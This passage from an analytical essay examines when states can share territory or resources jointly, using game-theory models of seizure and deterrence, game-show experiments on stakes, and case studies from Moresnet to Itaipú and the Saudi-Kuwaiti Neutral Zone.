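A temporary boom is dangerous for a similar reason. Suppose the asset yields *b* times its normal value this year, then returns to normal. A partner who seizes it now gains an extra *bv*/2 and gives up *d*(1/2 − *p*)*v*/(1 − *d*) in later years. With *d* at 0.9 and *p* at 0.25, the partner gives up 2.25*v*, so a boom of more than 4.5 times normal value breaks the agreement if there is no *F*. A permanent rise of the same size wouldn't break it, because the value of future sharing would rise as well. But if *F* alone was deterring the partners, a permanent rise could break it too.

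Economists know this problem from the study of cartels. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, analysed firms that keep prices high without a binding contract because undercutting the others would lead to a lasting return to competition. A firm that slightly undercuts its rivals during a boom can take the whole market while demand is high. The punishment comes later, when demand may be back to normal, so a boom increases the temptation to undercut without increasing the punishment.

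*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984), an earlier version, contains the derivation. With *N* equal firms, a firm that cheats gains about *N* − 1 times its usual profit, and it cheats if that gain exceeds the future profit it would lose. With two firms the gain is one extra share, as in the condominium model. With eight, the number of cantons that shared Baden, it is seven extra shares, though seven partners can also push *p* lower than one could.

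The firms in this model lower their prices when demand is high, which reduces the gain from cheating enough that nobody cheats. But if they can choose only between the full cartel price and open competition, cooperation collapses whenever demand passes a threshold. Partners in a condominium would find it hard to adjust as the firms do. They could agree to leave some ore in the ground during a boom, but a partner that seized the mine could dig it up. This kind of restraint works only if a partner that seizes the resource can't get at what the others have left.

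The evidence from industry is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner found support for their model in the behaviour of American railways in the 1880s, the car industry in the 1950s and the price of cement, which tended to fall in good times. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, which tested the model on manufacturing data, found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions, but it did find that prices in the industries with the highest profit margins moved more strongly against the business cycle, as the model predicts. These results are more consistent with firms reducing the temptation to cheat in advance than with firms starting price wars whenever business is good.

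### When seizure makes the seizer stronger

The standoff deters seizure only if it leaves the seizer worse off than sharing did. Some assets, such as a fortress, a mountain pass or perhaps a powerful AI system, strengthen whoever holds them. If seizing the asset raises *p* to one half, the required *d* is 1, and no government is that patient, so only *F* can protect the agreement. The table shows how large *F* has to be, as a multiple of the asset's yearly value.

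| Seizer's yearly share in the standoff (*p*) | *F* needed if *d* = 0.5 | *F* needed if *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25*v* | None |
| 0.50 | 0.50*v* | 0.50*v* |
| 0.75 | 0.75*v* | 2.75*v* |

Patience helps when *p* is below one half, makes no difference at one half and does harm above it. A patient partner that expects to win the standoff also expects to hold most of the asset for many years, and a single payment is small compared with that.

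A yearly loss deters such a partner better than a one-off loss. With *d* at 0.9 and *p* at 0.75, a one-off loss would have to be 2.75 times the asset's yearly value, but a yearly loss of 0.275 times that value would be enough. Lost trade is more likely to recur than a diplomatic protest or a fine.

Powell derives a more general rule. Fighting is wasteful, so settling leaves a surplus beyond what the two sides could get by fighting. Bargaining fails when power shifts within one period by more than this surplus. The declining side attacks because its rival cannot credibly promise to remain generous once the rival is stronger. If war would destroy a tenth of the value at stake, two very patient states will fight when the expected shift in their chances of winning is more than about 11 percentage points. The size of the prize doesn't affect this threshold either, because the loss from war is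 a fraction of the prize.

The same rule covers the advantage of striking first, which makes buffers dangerous. A state that waits gives its rival the chance to strike, so waiting shifts power towards the rival. Powell also applies the argument to indivisible prizes. If two states are equally likely to win a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize, each can expect two-fifths of the prize from fighting but half from tossing a coin. However, the loser of the toss might still fight. A condominium is another way to allocate something that cannot be divided, and it depends just as much on the partners keeping their word.

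A partner can take everything gradually. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states that bargain repeatedly over territory, where holding more territory improves a state's chances in a war. In each round, one state announces a new division, and the other accepts it or fights. If power changes smoothly with territory, the states never fight, and the state making the demands takes a series of slices, each too small for the other to go to war over.

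In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory. If *d* is 0.9 and war would cost the other state a full year's income from the whole territory, the first state takes 1 per cent of the territory each round. Starting from an equal division, it has everything after fifty rounds. If territory had no effect on power, the first state would demand another 10 per cent of it at once and then stop.

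The outcome depends on how strongly territory affects power. The larger state gradually absorbs the smaller one when a small gain in territory greatly improves the odds of winning a war, but if the gain improves them only slightly, the two states move towards a stable and roughly equal division from almost any starting point. If a single concession, such as the far bank of a river, would suddenly make the other side much stronger, the weaker state may fight rather than concede, because it knows that further demands will follow.

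In Fearon's model, such a jump can cause war no matter how small it is, if the states are patient enough. Powell traces this to the assumption that war destroys a fixed amount, which becomes negligible compared with everything the states will divide over a long enough future. If war instead destroys a fraction of everything they will ever divide, only a large jump makes war certain. If that fraction is a tenth, the jump would have to be about 11 percentage points.

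The duplicate police forces of the New Hebrides made small encroachments of this kind difficult, so a partner that wanted more control had to risk a larger one. In Andorra, the clause on fighting men kept the territory from adding to either lord's strength.

### A long future and hard bargaining

Patience generally makes sharing easier to enforce, but it can also make an agreement harder to reach. In Fearon's 1998 model, two states bargain over which of two deals to adopt and then have to keep to it. Both would rather have either deal than none, but they prefer different ones. While they hold out, neither gets the benefits of cooperation. The longer they expect the deal to last, the more the better terms are worth and the less a year's delay matters.

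Suppose cooperation between two states is worth 1 a year in total, one possible deal splits it 60–40 and the other 40–60, and each state loses 0.1 a year until they agree. If they do not settle at once, the expected delay is two years at a discount rate of 10 per cent, four years at 5 per cent and twenty years at 1 per cent. Narrowing the difference between the deals shortens the wait. With splits of 52–48 and 48–52, the expected delay at a 10 per cent rate falls from two years to about four months.

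This casts doubt on Samuels's advice to settle every detail in advance. Each detail is another point on which the partners can hold out for better terms, and they have good reason to do so if they expect to live with those terms for centuries. By leaving title to Canton open, Britain and the United States reduced what each could win or lose in the negotiation, and the fifty-year term still gave both a reason to keep to the agreement.

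In the model, governments that expect a deal to be unenforceable have no reason to negotiate seriously over it. Those that did form a condominium therefore probably already expected sharing to work. Anyone who studies past agreements may conclude that the main difficulty was agreeing on terms, because governments never signed treaties where enforcement was hopeless.

### Do people cooperate less when more money is at stake?

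The models assume that partners compare gains and losses coldly. Experiments can test whether people do this as the sums grow. The largest sums come from television. In *Golden Balls*, a British game show, two finalists each chose whether to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, each took half. If only one stole, that player took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything.

van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012), in *Split or Steal?*, studied 574 finalists in 287 episodes broadcast between 2007 and 2009. The average jackpot was £13,416 and the median £4,300, when a typical British worker earned about £400 a week. The largest was £100,150, which one finalist stole from the other. Overall, 53 per cent chose to split. For jackpots of up to £500 the figure was 73 per cent. It fell to about 45 per cent for larger sums and was roughly flat above £1,500.

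A purely selfish player has no reason to split in a game that ends after one move. Many of these players evidently disliked the idea of stealing, for reasons such as guilt or embarrassment on national television. If they valued not stealing at a fixed sum, like *F*, cooperation should have kept falling as the jackpots rose. It fell at first, which suggests that some players did. But nearly half still split when they could have stolen tens of thousands of pounds, so they either valued not stealing very highly or valued it more as the amount grew.

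The players also judged the jackpot's size by comparison. Several hundred pounds is a large sum in an experiment, but it seemed trivial on a show where the jackpot might have been far bigger. Van den Assem and colleagues call such sums "big peanuts". In the early episodes, when contestants had seen little of the show, doubling the largest possible jackpot raised cooperation by more than 12 percentage points, with the actual jackpot unchanged. Players whose opponent had earlier tried to vote them off were also about 21 points less likely to split, though only 28 finalists were in that position.

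Most earlier experiments, however, found no effect of stakes, even when the sums reached several months' wages, as van den Assem and colleagues report. Cooperation hardly varied with the prize on the American show *Friend or Foe*, where players competed for about $3,500 on average. It rose with the prize on a similar Dutch show, where the median prize was €1,683. But contestants on other shows built up their prizes by answering trivia questions, so the players with the largest prizes may have differed in other ways, whereas the jackpot on *Golden Balls* depended mainly on chance.

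Findings of no effect also need some caution. In *Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers*, Larney, Rotella and Barclay pooled 31 studies with 3,233 participants because earlier results had conflicted and many studies were too small to detect an effect. The studies used two games, neither of which involves sharing something year after year. In both, one player offers another part of a sum of money. The second player can refuse the offer in the ultimatum game, leaving both with nothing, but has no say in the dictator game.

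Most experiments give each participant only one size of prize, but size can have a much stronger effect when the same people face several. In one experiment, 479 residents of the Tokyo area decided whether to give a partner 300, 800 or 1,500 yen, which the experimenters would double. When both players chose at the same time, 85 per cent gave away the 300 yen. Even among those who kept the 1,500 yen, three-quarters gave away the 300. Many also gave the 300 yen but kept the 1,500 when they already knew that their partner had cooperated. They seem to have been generous when it cost them little, and fear of being cheated can't be the whole explanation for keeping the larger sum.

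These experiments offer some support for the idea that people give way more easily over things that seem minor next to their other concerns. A minister with an empire and a European war to think about might see a Pacific archipelago as minor. But the experiments cannot show that states will share a low-value territory for a century. A finalist on *Golden Balls* never meets the same opponent in another final, so stealing doesn't put future sharing between them at risk. The two have no trade or alliance outside the game, and stealing one jackpot doesn't help a player steal the next.

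A finalist also decides alone and keeps the winnings, whereas the people who decide for a state may not bear the losses that fall on it. Powell shows how this can lead to war. A ruling faction may prefer to fight if victory makes it more likely to stay in power, even when the country as a whole would do better to settle. Rulers may therefore break an agreement even when the country would lose more than it gained.

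## What happened when the thing shared was valuable?

Some condominiums shared something valuable enough to make one partner want more than its share: a zinc mine, two populous duchies, an oilfield, a giant dam and a gulf with room for a naval base. Prussia seized the duchies, and the Prussian-led German Empire annexed the mining district after the zinc had run out. The oilfield, the dam and the gulf still have joint owners, although the oilfield and the dam earn billions of dollars a year.

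### Moresnet and its zinc

The Congress of Vienna, which redrew Europe's borders in 1815, failed to say who should have the district of Moresnet. Prussia and the Netherlands both claimed it because a valuable zinc mine lay between two of its villages. Their treaty of June 1816 gave one village to each and kept only the mine and the settlement around it, Kelmis, in common. Samuels gives no figure for the zinc, but its importance is clear from how they divided the district.

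The treaty set conditions for working the mine, and the two governments jointly held legislative and executive power. The French legal codes in force in 1815 stayed in place unless both governments agreed to change them. Police commissioners from the two states also acted jointly. Residents could bring civil lawsuits in either a Belgian or a Prussian court. The miners, who soon outnumbered the natives, kept their own nationality and remained subject to their own country's criminal law.

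A partner that seized Kelmis would have gained the other's half of the mine. Samuels reports no attempt to do so while there was still zinc to dig, and says Prussia became more aggressive only around 1900, after the mine was exhausted. Critics then accused it of obstructing the administration to force a settlement. This timing is the reverse of what the low-stakes view predicts. It also doesn't fit the model of a shrinking asset, in which the danger is greatest early in the decline and a fixed penalty for breach protects whatever is left.

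A change in the balance of power is one possible explanation, but it doesn't explain the timing well, because by 1900 Prussia had been much stronger than Belgium for decades. In 1816 Prussia's partner was a kingdom that the great powers had just enlarged as a barrier against France. By 1900 Prussia led an empire of 56 million people, and its partner was Belgium, with fewer than 7 million. Prussia could therefore expect to do better in a standoff than in 1816.

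The end of mining explains more. Without the zinc, joint rule brought Prussia little except the inconvenience of a low-tax district just across its border, whose natives escaped military service. Sharing had become more trouble than it was worth, and neither state had ever given up its original claim to the whole district. Prussia's conduct also fits this explanation. It obstructed the district's administration, which is a way to make a partner negotiate, when it could have sent soldiers if it wanted to seize the village.

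By the time Germany annexed Moresnet in 1915, it had invaded Belgium and occupied most of the country. It had no peace or trade with the Belgian government left to lose by breaking the agreement, so even a worked-out mine was worth taking. The annexation is therefore weak evidence about whether rivals can share a valuable mine. The decades of mining are better evidence, and they suggest that two states could share one.

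The partners never came to see the district as truly common property. In a 1925 ruling on claims for war damage there, Belgium's highest court held that Moresnet had belonged to the Netherlands since 1815 and to Belgium since 1830, and that the Treaty of Versailles had merely removed the obstacle of Germany's joint rights.

### Schleswig-Holstein and the contest for Germany

Denmark lost a war to Austria and Prussia in 1864 and that October gave up its rights in the duchies of Schleswig, Holstein and Lauenburg to the Austrian emperor and the Prussian king. The duchies had about a million inhabitants and, at Kiel, one of the best harbours on the Baltic. They were worth much more to Prussia, which wanted a navy and had territory nearby, than to Austria, which was hundreds of kilometres away. Austrian ministers had been willing to trade their share for land in Silesia, but the Prussian king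 refused.

Austria and Prussia tried to reduce friction with the Gastein Convention of 14 August 1865, which kept their joint title to the duchies but put Austria in charge of Holstein and Prussia in charge of Schleswig. Prussia bought out Austria's rights in Lauenburg. It also gained control of Kiel's harbour, military roads across Holstein and the right to build a canal there. This left Austria governing a distant duchy where Prussia had a naval base and a right of passage.

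Samuels argues that joint sovereignty over both duchies limited either state's ability to break the spirit of the agreement, but points out that such an arrangement is hard to monitor and could work only between states that trusted each other. Austria and Prussia did not trust each other, and had come close to war in 1850 over which would lead the German states before Prussia backed down.

In April 1866 Prussia allied with Italy against Austria. On 1 June Austria asked the assembly of the German Confederation, the league to which both powers belonged, to decide the future of the duchies. Prussia called this a breach of their agreement and sent troops from Schleswig into Holstein. The Austrian garrison was outnumbered and left without a fight. The war that followed lasted seven weeks, and in the Treaty of Prague of 23 August Austria transferred its rights in both duchies to Prussia.

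Samuels argues that a shared conservative ideology, exemplified by the Austrian statesman Metternich, helped the two partners deal with new political movements in the duchies. But Metternich had fallen from power in 1848 and died in 1859. Prussia's minister-president, Otto von Bismarck, dropped conservative solidarity when it got in his way. In the same month as the Italian alliance, he proposed a German parliament elected by all adult men, which alarmed conservatives in both countries. Shared ideology may have helped the partners fight Denmark together in 1864, but it did not keep them together once their interests diverged. Samuels seems to recognise this in a footnote describing the condominium as a placeholder until a shift in power let Prussia take over.

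The peace terms suggest that the duchies were more the trigger for the war than its cause. Prussia annexed Hanover and several other German states that had sided with Austria, but took no land from Austria itself. It also dissolved the German Confederation and excluded Austria from the new order in Germany. Leadership in Germany was a much larger reward for fighting a great power than two duchies would have been.

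In both the low-stakes view and the models, the prospect of conflict with the other partner deters seizure. Bismarck saw conflict with Austria as an opportunity, so it gave him a reason to break the agreement and seize Holstein. No rules for governing the duchies could have changed that. Even an uninhabited sandbank might have given him a pretext, though the duchies were unusually useful because the two armies could confront each other there.

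### The Saudi-Kuwaiti Neutral Zone

Saudi Arabia and Kuwait once shared a stretch of desert and now share only the resources beneath it. *Along the Kuwaiti-Saudi Border, Stability Is Built on Flexibility* (Al-Saif, 2021) traces the arrangement to a conference at Uqair in December 1922. There, Percy Cox, the British high commissioner in Iraq, settled a border dispute by giving Iraq land claimed by Ibn Saud, the ruler of Najd in central Arabia. Cox compensated Ibn Saud with about two-thirds of the territory that Britain had earlier treated as Kuwaiti. He also left a neutral zone of 5,770 square kilometres between Kuwait and Najd, in which both had equal rights. A British official represented Kuwait, then a British protectorate, at the conference.

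In 1922 neither government paid much attention to the Saudi–Kuwaiti neutral zone, which nomads crossed with their flocks. In 1938 prospectors found oil in southern Kuwait. Kuwait granted an American company a concession in the zone in 1948, and Saudi Arabia granted one to a different American company in 1949. The companies struck oil in March 1953, according to the encyclopedia article *Saudi Arabian–Kuwaiti neutral zone*. The two governments decided in October 1960 to divide the zone and signed the partition agreement on 7 July 1965.

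Each state annexed the half next to its own territory, but both kept equal rights to the oil in the whole zone. Thousands of oil workers needed a clear system of courts and police, which herders could do without. Al-Saif writes that the discovery made it necessary to settle who governed the installations and the people who worked there. Dividing the land met that need. Dividing the oil would have created a new problem, because a line that split the desert equally might leave most of the oil on one side. Sharing the output equally avoided this problem and required no agreement about geology. The existing sixty-year concessions gave both governments another reason to leave the oil undivided.

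The agreement did not settle what the line meant. Kuwait regarded it as an international border, while Saudi Arabia regarded it as an administrative line through territory that both still owned, which would have made the zone a condominium even after partition. Al-Saif credits such ambiguity with protecting the arrangement from conflict, but acknowledges that it also contributed to a dispute that stopped production for about five years.

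The dispute began when Saudi Arabia extended the American company Chevron's onshore concession for thirty years. Mills, in *Protracted Negotiations Yield Solution to Saudi-Kuwaiti Neutral Zone Dispute*, dates the extension to 2008, while Al-Saif dates it to 2009. Mills explains that Saudi Arabia had not consulted Kuwait, whose constitution bans foreign ownership of oil. Kuwait denied visas to Chevron's employees and wanted to build a new refinery on the site of the company's offices. The partners also disagreed over how to bring gas ashore from the undeveloped Dorra field. Saudi Arabia halted offshore production in October 2014, officially because of pollution from gas flaring, and onshore production stopped in May 2015.

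Before the shutdown, the offshore Khafji field produced about 280,000 barrels a day and the onshore Wafra field about 175,000, according to Argus Media. At an illustrative price of $50 a barrel, 450,000 barrels a day are worth about $8.2 billion a year. A partner that seized the whole zone would have gained the other half of that, about $4.1 billion a year before costs.

Saudi Arabia stopped oil production instead of taking the oil. Mills points out that the Saudis could replace the lost barrels from other fields, whereas Kuwait could do so only by straining its Burgan field. The stoppage therefore hurt Kuwait more and gave Saudi Arabia leverage without forcing it to break with an ally. Oil prices were falling at the time, and the unsold oil stayed in the ground. A stoppage at a dam would be more costly, because water that flows past idle turbines generates no power.

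The two governments signed a settlement on 24 December 2019. Its text is in the United Nations' *Supplementary Agreement to the Agreement between the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. Each state now has full sovereignty on its side of the line, which ended the Saudi argument that the land was still held in common. The two states still own the oil and gas equally throughout the zone. Each state must let the other's companies operate on its side, free of tax, and workers may use a special road across the border at any hour. Chevron agreed to leave its offices in Kuwait in return for compensation. Each side's company would choose one consultancy to value the offices, and those two consultancies would choose a third.

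The settlement covers offices and roads in detail but creates no court or arbitrator for future disputes. The two oil ministers must also agree on production levels, so either can still hold up output. Chevron's concession now runs to the end of 2046, and Al-Saif urges the two governments to decide well in advance what will follow it.

Output was slow to recover. It reached 264,000 barrels a day in October 2023, after a fire closed Khafji for several weeks (S&P Global, *Saudi-Kuwaiti Neutral Zone output rebounds to 264,000 b/d in October*, 2023). Kuwait's state oil company had announced a target of 700,000 for 2025. In May 2025 the partners announced their first discovery since production resumed (Nagraj, *Saudi Arabia and Kuwait announce 'highly significant' oil discovery in neutral zone*, 2025). The new well flowed at a little over 500 barrels a day.

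War in the Gulf then cut production again in 2026, an interruption that came from outside, unlike the one that began in 2014. Chevron (2026) told investors that it was running the zone at close to minimum rates to manage storage. Kuwait's total output fell to 580,000 barrels a day in May and recovered to 1.97 million in July, according to Janes (2026). By November Saudi Arabia was leading a recovery among oil exporters, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia leads OPEC+ production recovery toward pre-war levels* (2026).

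Saudi Arabia has been far stronger than Kuwait throughout, so its restraint needs explaining. Kuwait had powerful protectors, first Britain and later the United States. After Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition based largely in Saudi Arabia drove it out. The two partners also have a common rival in Iran, which claims part of the Dorra field. Their offshore agreement of 2000, reproduced by Marine Regions, requires them to negotiate the zone's eastern limit as a single party. The zone is very valuable, but it is a small part of Saudi Arabia's wealth. Kuwait's half of the output before the shutdown was about 225,000 barrels a day, only about 2 per cent of Saudi production.

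### Itaipú and the price of power

Brazil and Paraguay built their shared asset, the Itaipú hydroelectric dam. They had disputed the border near waterfalls on the Paraná River, and in 1966 they agreed to share equally any power the river could produce there. The treaty of 26 April 1973 describes the river's water resources as belonging to the two countries in condominium. The dam's reservoir later flooded the waterfalls. Itaipú can generate 14,000 megawatts, and in 2016 it produced a record 103 million megawatt-hours.

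The two countries own the dam equally and have equal power over the company that runs it. Annex C of the treaty sets the financial terms. Each country is entitled to half the electricity and must sell any unused part of its share to the other at preferential rates (MercoPress, 2026). Paraguay has always needed much less than half, so Brazil receives most of the output.

Under this rule, Brazil and Paraguay fight over price instead of ownership. Brazil wants the tariff limited to the cost of running the dam, while Paraguay wants to sell its surplus freely on the Brazilian market. In May 2024, after months of deadlock, they agreed on $19.28 per kilowatt for three years, up from $16.71, according to LatinFinance. Utilities pay this charge monthly on the capacity they contract. At 12,000 megawatts, it brings in nearly $2.8 billion a year, and each dollar added to the tariff raises another $144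 million a year.

The stakes had risen just before that deal. In 2023 the partners finished repaying the construction debt after decades of payments, so the dam could now produce either cheap electricity or a large surplus. The treaty also allowed a review of Annex C after fifty years. This jump in value led to a long argument about the tariff, rather than the threat to joint ownership that the simplest version of the low-stakes view would predict.

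It also led to spying. Agência Brasil (2025) reported that Brazil's intelligence agency had allegedly tried to get secret information from Paraguay's negotiators between June 2022 and March 2023. The operation began under President Jair Bolsonaro, and the government of his successor, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, says it cancelled the operation when it found out. Paraguay suspended the talks when the story came out in 2025. They resumed that November, after Brazil's foreign minister gave his Paraguayan counterpart a confidential report on the affair.

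The 2024 deal expires at the end of 2026, and the tariff should then fall towards operating costs, according to The Asunción Times' *Paraguay-Brazil Itaipu Treaty Talks Intensify*. But President Santiago Peña of Paraguay said his country would not accept a reduction, Canal Solar's *Paraguay maintains Itaipu tariffs and postpones agreement with Brazil* reported. In March 2026 Paraguay's foreign minister expected an agreement soon, but by late September the talks had paused again.

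By November Paraguay had a new president, Pedro Alliana. His government planned to settle the tariff by 31 December and leave the rest of Annex C for 2027, according to Bogarín (2026), in *Alliana viajará a Brasil para definir con Lula la tarifa de Itaipú*. Alliana and Lula met in early December and agreed to conclude a tariff deal. 5Días' *Paraguay y Brasil acuerdan fecha clave para negociar el Anexo C* reports that negotiators will meet in Brasília on 16 December. The presidents also discussed returning a cannon that Brazil captured in the Paraguayan War of 1864–70, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Lula e Aillana se encontram 1ª vez e concordam em fechar acordo* (2026).

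Brazil won that war and is still far stronger than Paraguay, yet it has not tried to take the dam. It would gain little, because the treaty already gives it most of the electricity. If it seized the dam, it would gain only the small part of the output that Paraguay uses and would no longer have to pay Paraguay. Itaipú paid Paraguay $239 million in the first half of 2026, according to LatinNews, which is a little under half a billion dollars a year at that rate. That is a large sum for Paraguay, but too small to justify Brazil invading a neighbour and trading partner.

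The dam's location also protects Paraguay. The border runs through the middle of the powerhouse, so Brazil would have to occupy Paraguayan territory to take all of it. An occupation could interrupt the electricity supply, which is the only thing Brazil wants from the dam.

Brazil's stakes may soon increase. *Como o acordo EUA-Paraguai em Itaipu afeta a energia no Brasil* (Fantin, 2026) reports that specialists expect Paraguay to use its full half of the dam's electricity by 2030, partly because of a planned data centre for artificial intelligence. The treaty permits this because the electricity would be consumed inside Paraguay. Seizing the dam would then gain Brazil half its output, rather than the small fraction it would gain now. Even so, Brazil would not urgently need the dam. Fantin adds that the country has many other sources of power and that Itaipú's electricity currently costs more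 than some of them, so losing the surplus might even lower Brazilian bills.

### The Gulf of Fonseca

El Salvador, Honduras and Nicaragua inherited the Gulf of Fonseca undivided from Spain. Their joint ownership came before a court because the gulf was valuable as a harbour. In 1914 Nicaragua signed the Bryan-Chamorro Treaty, which allowed the United States to build a naval base on the Nicaraguan part of the gulf, and El Salvador sued. In 1917 the Central American Court of Justice ruled that a co-owner could not let an outsider use common property without the others' consent, and it ordered Nicaragua to restore the legal position that existed before the treaty.

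Nicaragua rejected the ruling, the United States ignored it, and the court closed the following year. The Americans never built the base, but the court hadn't stopped them. They already had the Panama Canal, which was what they most needed in the region, and had signed the treaty with Nicaragua mainly to prevent anyone else from building a rival canal.

The International Court of Justice ruled on the gulf in 1992, as part of a wider case between El Salvador and Honduras. It upheld joint ownership of the waters beyond the three-mile coastal strips, and added that the three states could divide those waters if all agreed. It also awarded one disputed island to Honduras and two to El Salvador. Nicaragua had intervened in the case but was not a party, so the judgment did not bind it. One judge, Shigeru Oda, objected that international law had no such thing as a bay owned by several states.

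Samuels considers the gulf the most important precedent for shared waters. In Samuels's view, it shows that states can keep to the rules of a condominium when valuable fish and minerals are at stake, without getting into long conflicts or exhausting the resource. But in an earlier footnote, Samuels cites it as a case where the partners resolved their struggles only after "protracted legal action". Samuels also gives no figures for the catch or the state of the fish stocks, so the claim about depletion lacks support.

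Later events weaken the claim further. Honduras keeps soldiers on Conejo, a tiny island off its coast that El Salvador still claims. Nicaraguan patrols have repeatedly detained fishermen from the other two countries. In 2021 Honduras and Nicaragua signed a boundary treaty that covered the gulf without including El Salvador, although the 1992 judgment required the consent of all three to divide the waters.

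None of the three has seized the gulf, but doing so would be difficult. Each already has a coastal strip that includes the waters closest to its ports and villages. A state that claimed the rest would have to keep two neighbours' fishing boats out of waters they can reach within minutes. The gulf shows that states can share a moderately valuable resource without going to war over it, but it is weaker evidence that they manage the resource together.

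### What value changes

The table compares the five cases. "Gain from seizure" means what the strongest partner stood to gain, except in the gulf, where no partner was clearly dominant.

| Case | Value of the asset | Gain from seizure | Cost of breach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moresnet | Zinc, until the mine was exhausted | Half the mine, and later very little | Peace with Belgium, already lost by 1915 | Shared while the zinc lasted, annexed in wartime |
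| Schleswig-Holstein | About a million people and Kiel harbour | Full control of both duchies | A war that Bismarck was willing to fight | Seized within two years |
| Neutral Zone | About $8.2 billion of oil a year at $50 a barrel | Kuwait's half | The alliance with Kuwait, and trouble with its protectors | Land divided, oil still shared |
| Itaipú | Nearly $2.8 billion a year in charges | A small part of the power, and the payments to Paraguay | Invasion of a trading partner | Still shared, with disputes over price |
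| Gulf of Fonseca | Fish, minerals and a naval position | More fishing water | Conflict with two neighbours | Still shared, with local incidents |

The value of the asset does not predict which condominiums survived. How much a state stood to lose by breaking the agreement is a better predictor. Germany took Moresnet when it was already at war with Belgium, and Prussia marched into Holstein when it was ready to fight Austria anyway, so neither had much left to lose in its relations with its partner. Saudi Arabia and Brazil still had a great deal to lose, and they did not seize much richer assets.

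The stakes can be low even when an asset is valuable, if a partner would gain little by seizing it. Brazil already gets most of Itaipú's power, and Saudi Arabia has plenty of oil elsewhere. The low-stakes view can therefore explain these cases if "stakes" means that gain rather than the asset's worth. This makes the view more plausible but less helpful to anyone hoping to share something that each partner needs in full.

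High value made the partners quarrel more. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait lost about five years of production, and Brazil and Paraguay have repeatedly reopened the price of power. They fought over terms worth billions, but continued to accept that each owned half. Oil and electricity suit disputes over terms because the partners can measure and divide them, and neither government has to rule the other's citizens to collect its share. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait moved towards this arrangement in 1965, when they stopped sharing the Neutral Zone's land but kept sharing its oil.

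Good rules helped, but they took different forms. Itaipú has a company with equal representation, while the Neutral Zone went for decades without agreement on whether its dividing line was a border. Clear rules might have prevented the Saudi-Kuwaiti stoppage, which grew out of an extension that one partner granted alone, but they would not have saved the condominium in Schleswig-Holstein.

Both seizures were also the work of an expanding Prussia and the German Empire it created. They may be better evidence about Prussia and Germany between 1864 and 1915 than about shared mines and duchies. None of the three surviving cases has ever included a partner that wanted a war with the other owners.

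## What can the survivors prove?

Brazil and Paraguay might never have agreed to share a dam if either had wanted a war. Governments choose what to share and whom to share it with, so existing condominiums are not a representative sample of the territories that states could have shared. This selection effect can make a factor look important when it has no influence.

Suppose there are 1,000 disputed territories, half poor and half rich, and cautious governments agree to share 40 of the poor ones but only 4 of the rich ones. Wealth makes no difference after that, and half the condominiums of each kind last a century. Then 20 of the 22 survivors are poor, but so are 20 of the 22 failures. A historian who studies only the survivors might wrongly conclude that poverty preserved them. To learn whether low value helps, the historian has to compare how often poor and rich condominiums fail, which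 is hard because short-lived ones leave few records.

Even failure rates can mislead if governments choose their partners more carefully when more is at stake. Suppose 80 per cent of condominiums in poor territories last a century under friendly partners and 20 per cent under hostile ones, and that high value lowers both figures by 20 points. If friendly and hostile pairs share poor territories equally often, half of those condominiums last. If only friendly pairs share rich territories, 60 per cent of those condominiums last. Rich condominiums then look safer than poor ones, although high value makes failure more likely for both kinds of pair.

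Itaipú and the Neutral Zone may have survived because the states that shared them were already on good terms. Brazil and Paraguay had been at peace for a century when they signed their treaty in 1973. The survival of these two condominiums is therefore weak evidence that high value would not harm a condominium between less friendly states.

### Easy cases and hard cases

Lauterpacht objected that states friendly enough to run a condominium would find something simpler. If that is right, there is another selection effect, because the few working condominiums have unusually cooperative partners and their record makes sharing look easier than it would be for other states.

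Samuels replies that people have proposed condominiums only in the most extreme cases, after everything else had failed. That would bias the record against condominiums, much as a hospital that takes only the sickest patients has a high death rate. Using the figures above for poor territories, a record of only friendly partners would show 80 per cent of condominiums lasting and a record of only enemies would show 20 per cent, while the average for both is 50 per cent.

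There are historical cases of both kinds. Canton was one of the easy ones, but it also shows a gap in Lauterpacht's argument, because joint control was itself the simple solution. The New Hebrides fit both accounts. In 1904 Britain and France settled most of their colonial disputes, including those over Egypt and Morocco, by simpler means, and the New Hebrides were among what remained for joint rule.

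Brčko is the clearest hard case. The Carter Center's *Approaches to Resolving Territorial Conflicts* says that the arbitrators had a year to draw a line there between the two halves of Bosnia but took about four. Their March 1999 award created a self-governing, demilitarised district that belonged to both halves at once. The Carter Center attributes its acceptance to a large international military force and close political supervision, rather than to any belief that the award was correct, so Brčko is better evidence of what peacekeepers can do than of how well enemies can share territory.

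Sharing went less smoothly in Mostar, another Bosnian city under international supervision. Bosniaks and Croats agreed in 1995 to run a central zone together but did not agree on its size. The European Union's administrator, Hans Koschnick, chose a large zone. Croats rioted and attacked him, and negotiators later shrank the zone. The city still had seven municipal authorities, each with its own police.

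Historians often know why the partners in a condominium chose to share, so they can at least tell which way a case is likely to mislead. The lawyer James Schneider, whose encyclopedia entry Samuels quotes, therefore goes too far in concluding that every condominium is too much of a special case to yield general rules. But historians can't combine cases of friendly partners with cases of desperate ones and expect the two biases to cancel.

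### Small disputes that nobody shared

If low value led states to share, condominiums would be common in minor disputes. Samuels complains that negotiators overlook them there.

Hans Island is a bare rock of little more than a square kilometre between Canada and Greenland. Canada and Denmark left it out when they agreed on the surrounding seabed boundary in 1973. From the 1980s, visiting Canadians and Danes put up flags and left bottles of spirits for the other side. In 2015 two academics, Michael Byers and Michael Böss, proposed making the island a condominium, but the two governments divided it in June 2022.

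Two allies disagreed about a worthless island for 49 years without sharing it or fighting over it. This makes it harder to credit joint sovereignty with keeping the peace at Pheasant Island, because France and Spain might have been just as peaceful without it.

Kasikili/Sedudu is an uninhabited sandbar in the Chobe River, between Botswana and Namibia. The two countries could not settle its ownership and took the case to the International Court of Justice, which awarded all of it to Botswana in December 1999. The court also held that boats from both countries could use the channels on either side of the sandbar on equal terms.

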